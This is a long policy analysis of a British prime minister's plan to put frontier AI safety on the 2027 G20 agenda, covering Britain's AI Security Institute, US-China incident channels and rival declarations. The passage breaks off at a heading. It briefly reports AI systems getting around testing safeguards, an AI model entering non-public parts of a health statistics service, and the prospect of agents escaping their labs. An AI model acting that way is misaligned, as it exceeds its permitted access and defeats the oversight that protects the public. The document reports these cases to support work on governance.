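The lack of national regulators with legal power may matter more than the lack of a committee. Like G20 agreements, Basel standards are not legally binding. To the extent that they work, it is because each country has a banking supervisor that can write them into its own rules and punish banks that break them. If the G20 agreed a standard for frontier AI, most of its members would have no authority ready to apply it. Britain's obvious candidate, the AI Security Institute, has access to models only because companies allow it.

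Brown had two other advantages. Every government at his summit was losing trade, jobs or tax revenue, so none needed persuading that the danger was real. He also had money to offer. The $1.1 trillion included much larger resources for the International Monetary Fund, which gave poorer members something to gain. Burnham's nearest equivalent is his offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries, which is useful and cheap but includes no financing.

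The preparation was different too. London was the second leaders' summit in five months. George W. Bush hosted the first in Washington in November 2008, and its action plan set a deadline of 31 March 2009 for many tasks, two days before Brown's summit. That plan in effect set part of Britain's agenda. The Miami summit would have to set similar tasks for Manchester, for instance by asking officials to report on AI incidents during 2027. The text going to the leaders includes no such task.

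AI should be easier to regulate than banking in one respect, because rules for frontier AI would apply to a handful of companies rather than thousands of banks. But the speed of AI makes it harder. Basel III arrived about twenty months after the London summit, and regulators phased it in over most of the following decade. Bank capital meant roughly the same thing in 2019 as in 2009, but a test for frontier models could be useless within a year.

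The bodies that came out of the 2009 summit may offer Burnham a modest place to start. In the week that ministers met in Chapel Hill, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, The Next Web reports. The board already has a common format, published in 2025, for financial firms to report cyber incidents and other operational failures. Britain could ask it to add details specific to AI, such as whether an agent was involved and whose model it ran on. Because this would use an existing institution and cover a single sector, it would be hard to object to under the Carolina Principles, and banking supervisors could make their banks comply. It would not address a model that escapes inside an AI company, but it could be working before the leaders meet in Manchester.

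## Whether Britain can be an honest broker

As G20 president, Burnham can put AI first on the agenda, but any member can block the result because the G20 works by consensus. His answer is that Britain can act as an "honest broker". He used the phrase with reporters before his UN speech and, according to Teknisk Ukeblad, again in the speech.

To act as a broker, Britain needs access to the other governments, enough of their trust, and something to offer them, but it does not need to be neutral. The United States brokered the Camp David agreement between Egypt and Israel in 1978 although it was Israel's closest ally. Egypt accepted this partly because the United States had influence over Israel. But a broker that favours one side is useful only if it will sometimes press that side, and the greatest doubt about Britain is whether it would do so.

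### Britain's ties

ABC News reports that Burnham based his claim to be an honest broker on good relations with the United States and Europe and "a strong dialogue" with China. The ties he listed in his speech varied in strength, from being America's closest ally to working with China, and governments can have a strong dialogue while agreeing on very little.

Burnham's meetings that autumn support the American and European parts of the claim. On 12 October, he told MPs that he had discussed the Middle East, Ukraine and the Falkland Islands with Trump, and the coming UK-EU summit with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In Berlin, he and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had agreed a partnership against sabotage and other hybrid attacks. Trump had called Burnham "a nice guy" but "unfortunately" a liberal. That was fairly generous, since Burnham had often spoken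 about Trump, and seldom kindly, according to the British Foreign Policy Group's *Prime Minister Burnham and the Case of the Unescapable Foreign Policy*.

The same meetings show how much Britain wants for itself. Burnham went to New York to ask Trump for air-defence missiles for Ukraine, and he was also asking the EU for easier food trade. Washington or the EU could make its help depend on what Britain does about AI, perhaps without saying so. BFPG thinks Britain is "a long way from not needing the United States as an ally", which limits how hard Burnham can push Washington.

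The Commonwealth and the CPTPP, which Burnham also listed, include neither the United States nor China, but they give Britain regular contact with the G20 members India, Canada, Australia, Japan and Mexico. Saudi Arabia, also in the G20, has a recent reason to be grateful to Britain, because a British tanker aircraft had flown 14 refuelling missions to support it by the time Burnham addressed MPs.

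Britain has poor relations with two other members, Russia and Argentina. British sanctions now cover more than 90 per cent of Russia's oil-producing capacity. Argentina claims the Falklands, and Burnham used his UN speech to insist on the islanders' wish to remain British. Either government could hold up a text on AI for reasons unrelated to AI.

Washington and Beijing can talk without Britain. Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States the day after Burnham's speech. Britain may be more useful to governments without frontier AI developers of their own, because the two powers could otherwise settle AI standards without them.

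### The AI Security Institute as a diplomatic asset

Britain's best qualification is the AI Security Institute (AISI), the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Cavanaugh and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, attribute this access to trust. But it shows only that one American company trusted AISI, not that the American government does, let alone the Chinese government.

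The access is still very useful in a negotiation. AISI's staff have studied models that other foreign governments could not see, so they can tell a G20 working group which tests are practical and which sound good but would measure very little. India or Brazil could ask them what a new model can do, although AISI would have to leave out anything a company had told it in confidence. Diplomats who broker technical agreements usually know less about the subject than the parties do, but British diplomats would know more than most of the governments in the room.

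This will impress China less. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Britain also shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance. If AISI asked to test a Chinese company's unreleased model, Beijing would have to assume that Washington might see the results. AISI can test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but only after their release.

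AISI therefore knows American frontier models best. That helps Britain explain them to other countries, but it would be a poor basis for checking whether American and Chinese companies were both keeping to an agreement. China would probably want inspectors from countries that are not American allies.

Even Britain's access to American AI is insecure. Cavanaugh and Singer wrote in July that it was unclear whether Britain would get the most advanced AI capabilities, and on what terms. Two months later the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

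### The June 2026 export controls

A government can also cut off access to a model, even if the company that makes it has not changed its mind. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July. Foreign customers could not use them for nearly three weeks.

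AISI's arrangement is with Anthropic, which has to obey American law, so the Commerce Department could do this without breaking a promise to Britain. AISI's own researchers may have kept some access during those weeks, but the department had shown that it could take a model away from foreigners at short notice.

Five days after the order, leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Britain would be an obvious candidate. Membership could make its access more secure, since Washington would find it more awkward to cut off a named partner than a foreign customer. But the United States would presumably decide who counted as trusted, which would give members another reason not to annoy it.

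British ministers continued to stress cooperation. On 23 June, with the models still withdrawn, a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was working through AI summits, the G7, the UN and partnerships with other countries' security institutes (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). None of those forums had authority over the Commerce Department.

Darren Jones, the former cabinet minister, has said that AISI's access is part of why Britain stays aligned with the United States. If he is right, the access that best qualifies Britain as a broker also makes it less independent. The more Burnham's G20 plan relies on AISI's knowledge, the more he stands to lose by displeasing the US government, which can withdraw that access.

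But Burnham has not always sided with Washington. He banned trade with Israeli settlements in the West Bank despite the risk of American criticism. He also called for global AI standards on the day Trump rejected international control of AI. A Press Association report carried by Nation.Cymru described this as putting him on a "collision course" with the president. Neither disagreement had yet forced him to choose between AISI's access and something Washington opposed, because the standards were still only an aim.

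### What Britain can offer

Burnham has most to offer the countries that use frontier AI without building it. On 30 November he said he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office added that the Budget had provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how much was for testing, or whether any was for helping other governments. A country with no testing body might want British staff for several months, but AISI also has to keep up with new models at home.

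The United States already has testers and most of the leading companies, so Britain has to offer it something else. The best offer is probably a single set of tests that other countries would accept. American companies would then avoid repeating similar evaluations in a dozen places, and OpenAI has already called for common measurements. Britain could offer China, which is outside the international network of AI institutes, a part in writing the tests. This would cost Britain little money, but it might lose some goodwill in Washington.

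Cavanaugh and Singer suggest that British industry could be another source of influence. They point to chip and infrastructure firms such as Fractile and OLIX, and to Britain's strength in AI models for scientific research, as things Britain could offer the United States and China in return for access to their capabilities. The idea is sensible over ten years, but it will not help Burnham much by November 2027. These companies are still growing, and some British data-centre projects face fifteen-year waits amid a backlog of grid connections. Selling advanced chip technology to China would also cause a row with the United States, so Britain could not easily make both countries the same offer.

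Britain is fairly well placed to broker between the United States and middle-sized countries because of its ties, AISI's expertise and the offer of common tests. It is much less well placed to broker between the United States and China. A need for the first kind of brokering arose the day before Burnham's speech, when a group of middle-sized countries published their own text.

### The Finnish-Norwegian declaration

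On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the UN in New York. It is less than a page long, and the full text is on the Finnish president's website (President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

The leaders begin with AI's potential to improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies. They then refer to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They also mention warnings from scientists and executives that AI could develop faster than people's ability to manage its risks. Their main principle is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They want governments to strengthen oversight without making access to AI's benefits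 more unequal between countries.

The declaration has three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
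3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain thresholds of capability.

The declaration's language is softer than some of the coverage implied. The leaders used "mandatory" in a demand addressed to companies, but they did not promise to pass laws making the testing compulsory. They asked states only to "explore" the institution, so a government could sign without changing anything at home. The Future of Life Institute responded a week later by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, which the declaration does not mention.

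News reports gave different numbers of signatories, mostly because some counted leaders and others counted countries. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to Stubb's office (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Aguirre therefore slightly overstated the number when he wrote of 22 countries. The list then grew to 21 countries and the Commission by 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and to 26 countries three days later, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Neither the United States nor China was among them.

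The first signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian initiative included Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as well as much of northern Europe. Five of them belong to the G20 in their own right: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. The Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم reported in *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) that Guterres welcomed the initiative.

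### Britain's absence

Britain was not among the signatories, and Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, a few hours before Burnham spoke at the UN, that the British government was under pressure to join. Jones's criticism was the most pointed, because he thought Britain could sign and still act as a broker with the United States.

Burnham replied that the G20 plan would include such initiatives. That is a reason to bring several texts together, but it does not explain why Britain could not also sign one of them. Norway is also outside both the G20 and the EU, so its government has no seat in the negotiations that would include its own proposal. Burnham could solve this by inviting Norway as a guest, as Rubio did with Poland.

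Disagreement about the main principle cannot be the explanation, to judge by what Burnham proposed ten weeks later.

| Subject | Finnish-Norwegian declaration | Manchester Compact (proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control | Humans must always retain control over AI systems |
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluation | Independent experts check that developers manage the risks |
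| Evaluators' access | Enough to assess the risks | Not mentioned |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Developers report quickly |
| New international institution | States should explore one | Not mentioned |

The two texts differ most where the United States is most likely to object. The White House had wanted the G20 not to set up any new AI institutions, and compulsory testing before release could delay American products. The most likely explanation for Britain's absence is that Burnham did not want to sign a call to explore an international AI authority just before meeting Trump for the first time and then asking for his help at the G20. This is an inference from the timing and the wording, and there may have been other reasons too. Burnham was two months into the job and might simply have wanted a plan of his own.

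As of 6 December, Britain does not appear to have signed the September declaration, but it has moved closer to the countries that did. On 12 November, Narayan and his Norwegian counterpart, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the statement, AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share good practice in testing, and the two governments would look for ways to make their international initiatives reinforce each other. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention the declaration, although it would have been an easy place to announce a British signature.

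Britain's endorsement of the Paris Declaration of 9 November is more revealing. The text lists September's Finnish-Norwegian declaration among the efforts that "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". In places it goes further, committing signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, with independent evaluation by third parties. The Canadian government's copy, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names six governments without Britain, while the Dutch government's list of nine includes it. The declaration stayed open for endorsements, so Britain probably joined after the first six.

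### Two readings of the decision

On the more favourable reading, Britain did not sign the declaration because it wanted to keep the United States in the talks. Trump had just rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and the United States, as the previous G20 president, will help to run Britain's G20 year. If Burnham had signed, the Americans could have treated the Manchester Compact as the declaration under another name. Endorsing one group's text would also have made it harder for Britain, as chair, to ask the other countries for compromises. France, Italy, Japan, India and Brazil were not on the launch list either, so Britain's absence proves little about its relations with Washington.

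On the less favourable reading, Britain stayed out because it is not neutral. Signing would have committed it to almost nothing, and it agreed with most of the text. If American displeasure was enough to stop it signing something so mild, other governments may wonder what it would do over a rule that cost American companies money. Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, one of the parties, in the same speech in which he offered to be a broker. Carter (2026) put the alliance in her headline, *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*, and Britain's role as a possible bridge further down. Chinese officials may also remember Bletchley, where Britain invited China for the declaration but left it out of the second day's agreement on testing.

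The Paris Declaration complicates both readings. Britain signed it without the American government, so it does not simply wait for Washington's permission. But if Britain could sign without losing the Americans, it is less obvious that it had to stay out of the September text to keep them. One possible explanation is that Washington could tolerate the Paris text, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed and which builds on existing evaluation frameworks, but not a call for a new international institution.

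On both readings, Britain stayed out with Washington in mind. They differ on whether Burnham will ever use the goodwill he gained to ask the Americans for something they do not want to give. Events before December could not settle that, because a patient broker and an obedient ally would have behaved in much the same way.

AISI's draft standards could provide the first evidence. If they guarantee evaluators the access that the Compact leaves out, Britain will have asked American companies, in writing, for something they don't want to give. Weak standards would be harder to interpret, because brokers often start with terms everyone can accept and add to them later.

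Other governments would learn more from how Burnham handles objections during 2027. Suppose the United States refuses a deadline for reporting incidents and China refuses visits by foreign experts. If Britain drops the deadline at once but spends months pressing China on the visits, its bias will be plain. If it looks for a compromise on both, China has some reason to trust it despite its alliance with the United States. British officials could also show the declaration's signatories an early draft and let them change it, which would go some way toward keeping Burnham's promise to bring their initiative into his own.

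If the favourable reading is right, Britain should also get something in return for its restraint. By the Manchester summit, the United States would have to accept at least one commitment on frontier AI that it had not already made for its own reasons. An agreement to tell other governments promptly when an American model causes harm abroad would count, because foreigners would get most of the benefit, but promises on third-party evaluation would not, since the White House was arranging that for its leading developers anyway.

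A second round of export controls would be the hardest test. If Washington again withdrew a model from foreign users during Britain's presidency, Burnham could ask for an exemption for AISI alone or for rules that protected every G20 member with a serious testing body. The exemption would probably be easier to get, but India, Brazil and the declaration's signatories would have good reason to pay attention to his choice.

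## Whether the United States and China could agree

By the time Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, the American and Chinese governments had both endorsed human control of AI in some form and agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. They disagree about who should make international rules. China wants the UN to lead, while the Trump administration objects to anything it regards as global governance.

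### What Washington refuses and what it does itself

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his government would have no part in any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. He also gave AI a new official name, "super intelligence", a term researchers usually reserve for systems far more capable than people. Hits Radio quotes him as promising to "encourage it, not rein it in" and to watch it closely through the Department of Justice. That department mostly acts after someone has broken the law, so his approach is very different from checking models for danger in advance.

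Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States at the Security Council the next day. He argued that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He had held this position since at least February, when he said "We totally reject global governance of AI" (EconoTimes, *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency*, 2026). In June the State Department offered an alternative, a Declaration on AI Opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the official who unveiled it, wanted free-market economies to form partnerships and governments to stop approaching AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

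Burnham can't expect the administration to drop a position it has repeated this often. But none of these officials objected to testing AI or to discussing its dangers with other governments. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, Kratsios wrote that the United States was "committed to diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence", as long as the dialogue did not turn into global governance.

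The administration also intervenes in frontier AI at home. The White House's AI task force expects leading developers to arrange outside evaluation by the end of December, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Burnham has proposed nothing that forceful. The administration seems to object less to controls on AI than to other countries having a say in them.

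The Compact's chances depend partly on what American officials decide "global governance" covers, since the phrase is vague. It certainly covers a new institution but probably not voluntary standards, because the United States accepted a reference to international standards in the Carolina Principles. Burnham's best approach is therefore to ask each government to apply the guardrails to its own companies. EconoTimes reports that he has similarly described the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis as countries agreeing on principles they could apply at home.

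### Burnham's first meeting with Trump

Burnham and Trump met in New York on 22 September, the day they both spoke. Burnham did not mention AI when he later told MPs which subjects he and Trump had discussed, but his statement was mainly about foreign conflicts, so the omission is not good evidence that they avoided it.

Trump's and Burnham's later remarks suggest that neither persuaded the other. During Xi's visit that week, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Burnham kept his G20 plan and proposed four guardrails in November.

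### The Security Council briefing

The Security Council deals with threats to peace, so France, which called the meeting of 23 September, had to explain why AI belonged there. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses (Center on International Cooperation). Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wanted countries to make common rules within the UN.

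Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, used the meeting to promote the G20 plan. He said technology leaders had made clear that "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster, and that they were right. Kratsios gave the American answer at the same meeting. Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must control AI, but said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any international dialogue should work by consensus. Russia and the United States can both veto a Council resolution, which partly answers the argument that Burnham should have gone to the UN, although both can also block a text at the G20.

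The four invited experts and executives were closer to one another than the governments were. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests:

- Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and rapid systems for reporting incidents.
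- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted common tests, ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and notification of incidents that matter for global security.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted stronger standards for disclosing incidents, and suggested making companies share the full record of what an agent did.

Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents in July, warned against fear-based narratives and thought the greater danger was an imbalance of power between those who have strong AI and those who do not. He and Bengio would probably disagree about much of the Compact. But all four wanted better information about incidents, so that is the most promising subject for a wider agreement.

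No Chinese developer was among them. Zhang (2026) had reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that two Chinese companies were expected to brief the Council, but Xinhua's accounts of the meeting list only the four speakers above. Burnham's consultations have been similarly one-sided. The three company leaders he named to MPs in November all work for American-owned companies.

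### What China wants

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have a stronger voice. He wanted countries to coordinate their rules and technical standards and to agree soon on a global framework with broad support (Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026)). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China is therefore closer to Burnham than the United States is on the general idea of common standards.

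Fu's main objection was to exclusive "small circles" that make other countries choose sides. He said such groups split technical standards and make systems incompatible, and that every country has a right to choose its own AI products. This criticism fits American efforts to organise allies and restrict sales of advanced chips. It could also apply to Britain if Burnham ended up with only American allies, and Chinese companies had to meet standards they had not helped to write.

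China has also initiated its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. Fu invited more countries to join it and called it the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. China may therefore support international standards but prefer to develop them in Shanghai or at the UN rather than in Manchester.

At home, the Chinese authorities released a third version of their AI safety framework on 14 September, with an updated classification of risks. In November, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could cover unreleased models, which Burnham's published guardrails do not mention.

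*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay the same month called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought this was the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as a Western worry that Chinese officials do not share.

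China could share the worry without accepting every remedy. Fu encouraged open-source development, which also helps Chinese companies win users abroad. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as trying to win over the rest of the world with open-source AI. Burnham's fourth guardrail is hard to reconcile with open weights, so it could hurt Chinese companies more than American ones.

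### The September deal on AI incidents

Trump and Xi ended a three-day summit in Washington by agreeing to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel between their governments for AI incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthrough, though some experts thought such steps could stop problems from escalating.

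The two governments published almost the same wording, which is a good sign in a negotiation, but they gave the dialogue different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The difference is trivial, but it suggests that drafting would take some work in a group of 21 members.

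At talks before the summit, the American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, relates. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later described a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. In practice the channel would probably work like this:

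1. An American or Chinese model causes, or nearly causes, serious harm.
2. The government of the country where the developer is based learns of it, most likely from the developer.
3. That government decides whether the incident is serious enough to report.
4. Its officials alert the other government, which decides how to respond.

By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who compared the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argued that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

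OpenAI's incident in Australia shows why the threshold matters. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June, one of its models entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials might have thought the incident too minor to report, while Chinese officials who discovered the intrusion could reasonably have suspected espionage. A prompt call from Washington would have helped, but a government caught spying would also call it an accident, so Beijing would have wanted some evidence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that cooperation could start with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Here, that might mean a partial log of what the model did.

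The deal is a useful model for the G20 because it addresses one practical problem and needs no new institution, which keeps it within what Kratsios will accept. Burnham could ask every G20 government to name a contact for AI incidents and promise to alert other countries when a model from its territory has harmed them. The bilateral channel would not help Australia, because it does not commit Washington or Beijing to alert any other country.

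The channel could also compete with Burnham's plan. If the two powers can warn each other privately, they have less reason to accept duties towards nineteen other members, and American officials can cite the channel as proof that diplomacy works without global governance. But a government can only pass on what it knows, so the channel depends on developers reporting incidents quickly, which is Burnham's second guardrail. On incidents, at least, the two plans work well together.

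### From Shenzhen to the Manchester Compact

On 10 November Bessent said the United States expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". These subjects overlap closely with Burnham's first and third guardrails, but exchanging good practice does not require any company to follow it. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

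Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control, and that Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation.

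The two accounts do not contradict each other, since Fu had already told the Security Council that people should keep the final decision on military uses of AI. But "involved" is a weak word. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target that an AI system has chosen is involved but has little control. Governments could likewise agree to Burnham's core principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, while each decides for itself what control means.

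Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI risks. This is encouraging for Burnham because it suggests that China is willing to discuss safety before the dispute over chips is settled.

The rivalry will be harder to set aside if the standards slow companies down. Bessent said that American AI companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. On that reasoning, the United States should reject any rule that slows its own companies unless it can verify that Chinese companies are slowing down too. Verification could require each country to show outsiders some of its most valuable technology. Amodei proposed to the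 Security Council that states develop ways to check each other's commitments, but neither government has agreed to such checks.

Incident alerts avoid most of the difficulty because they do not delay a model's release, but the difficulty remains for independent checks. Each country could use its own experts and give the others a summary of the results, which would protect commercial secrets but require considerable trust. China would have little reason to accept the AI Security Institute's findings about an American model, and the United States would have little reason to accept a Chinese laboratory's findings about a Chinese one.

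The United States may also have reason to want some safeguards whatever China does. If an agent escapes from a company in California, American networks are among the most likely to be harmed, so better monitoring inside that company protects Americans even if no Chinese company copies it. This argument is persuasive for measures that burden companies little, such as monitoring and incident reports, but less so for a long pause in development, which could benefit a less careful competitor.

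### A "coalition of the willing"

Politico's account of Burnham's plan in early December introduced another possibility. The headline of Enikos' Greek summary, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), refers to a "coalition of the willing", which is usually a group of countries that goes ahead when a larger body cannot agree. According to Enikos, Britain's first task at the G20 will be to win consensus on technical standards, and Burnham must deal with American reservations, China's ambitions, disagreements within his own government and a very tight timetable.

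Enikos also reports that Burnham admitted he had needed persuading to put a separate AI minister in his cabinet. Burnham remarked on how much the importance of the issue had changed during his four months in office, and some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked the comment on WhatsApp. The mockery may be unfair, since the evidence about AI did change considerably in that time. But other governments will want to know whether his interest will last through a year of negotiations.

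Burnham could start a coalition with the governments that had backed two existing texts. Britain had already signed the Paris Declaration, and the Finnish-Norwegian declaration remained open for endorsements. He could invite these governments to apply stricter standards among themselves.

If Burnham announced a coalition at the start of 2027, American and Chinese officials might conclude that he had given up on them, and China could fairly call it another small circle. Keeping the coalition as a fallback would help him negotiate, because both governments would know that other countries might write standards without them, and that their companies would then have to meet those standards to sell in some large markets.

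### Weak text, strong text or no agreement

Burnham's G20 negotiations could end in a weak text that every member accepts, a strong text that only some accept, or no agreement. The value of any agreement depends heavily on whether the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, take part.

| Outcome | With the United States and China | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Weak text | Shared principles, and perhaps contacts for incidents | A statement by countries that mostly use AI |
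| Strong text | Checks on frontier models, including unreleased ones | Conditions on models that companies sell in those countries |
| No agreement | Their bilateral channel and each country's own rules | The same |

A weak text is the most likely of the three. American, Chinese and Russian officials have all endorsed human control in some form, so negotiators should be able to keep a sentence about it. The text would not change how any company behaves, but it could give officials a basis for technical work, particularly if leaders set a date for agreeing what counts as a serious incident. One danger is that leaders would treat signing it as an achievement and move on, as they largely did after adopting AI principles in 2019. Adopting a weak text without the United States and China would be almost pointless, since it would impose no duties and leave out most of the developers.

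A strong text could achieve much more if both the United States and China joined. Their governments could require incident reports, let independent experts examine unreleased models, and punish companies that refused. No other group of countries has the legal power to impose these rules on most frontier developers, which supports Krasodomski's condition that both take part.

Without the United States and China, a strong agreement would work mainly by controlling access to its members' markets. A group that included the EU, Britain, Canada and Australia could ban the sale of models that had not passed independent tests. Many developers would probably comply to keep their customers. Others might release their models late in those countries or not at all, and nobody could stop people from downloading open-weight models. The rules would also not cover models that a company used only for its own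 research, where recursive self-improvement would be most likely to begin.

Companies could fill part of this gap by signing up on their own, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did in Paris. An American company can promise to let foreign experts examine its unreleased models without waiting for its government to join an agreement. But it could withdraw the promise if a competitor pulled ahead, and the Commerce Department could stop it from sharing the models, as the export controls in June showed.

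If the United States adopted the standards without China, they would cover most of the leading companies and could do a lot to prevent an escape from one of their laboratories. They would do less to prevent misuse, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed ones by months, so an attacker might only have to wait for an open model to catch up. If China joined but the United States didn't, the standards would cover too few of the leading developers, and Britain would be very unlikely to sign them against American wishes.

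Without an agreement, the American and Chinese governments would still have their channel, the EU would still have its law, and Britain could still test the models that companies chose to share. Burnham would have lost most of a year, though the drafts might be useful after a serious incident. One advantage of an open failure over a weak text is that the public would know governments had not dealt with the problem.

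Amodei's suggestions to the Security Council point to a better result than any of these: a narrow but firm text. He proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Another good candidate is a duty to warn any country harmed by an AI system, because it requires no new institution, delays no product and builds on something Trump and Xi have already accepted. The two leaders are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the Miami summit in mid-December, when Burnham takes over the G20 presidency. If they agreed there on what counts as an incident, he could begin 2027 by asking the rest of the G20 to adopt their definition.

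## The AI defence partnership with the United States

Burnham gave the partnership one sentence in his UN speech. Stan quotes him as saying that "we are developing" it, and he gave its purpose as the protection of critical national infrastructure. The two governments were still developing the partnership, so he was announcing an intention.

Critical national infrastructure is the British government's term for the facilities, systems and networks whose loss would seriously damage essential services, national security or the running of the state. It includes power stations, water treatment plants, hospitals, phone networks, ports and central government, and ministers added data centres in 2024. Private companies own much of it, so the government cannot protect it just by giving orders.

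### What the two governments have announced

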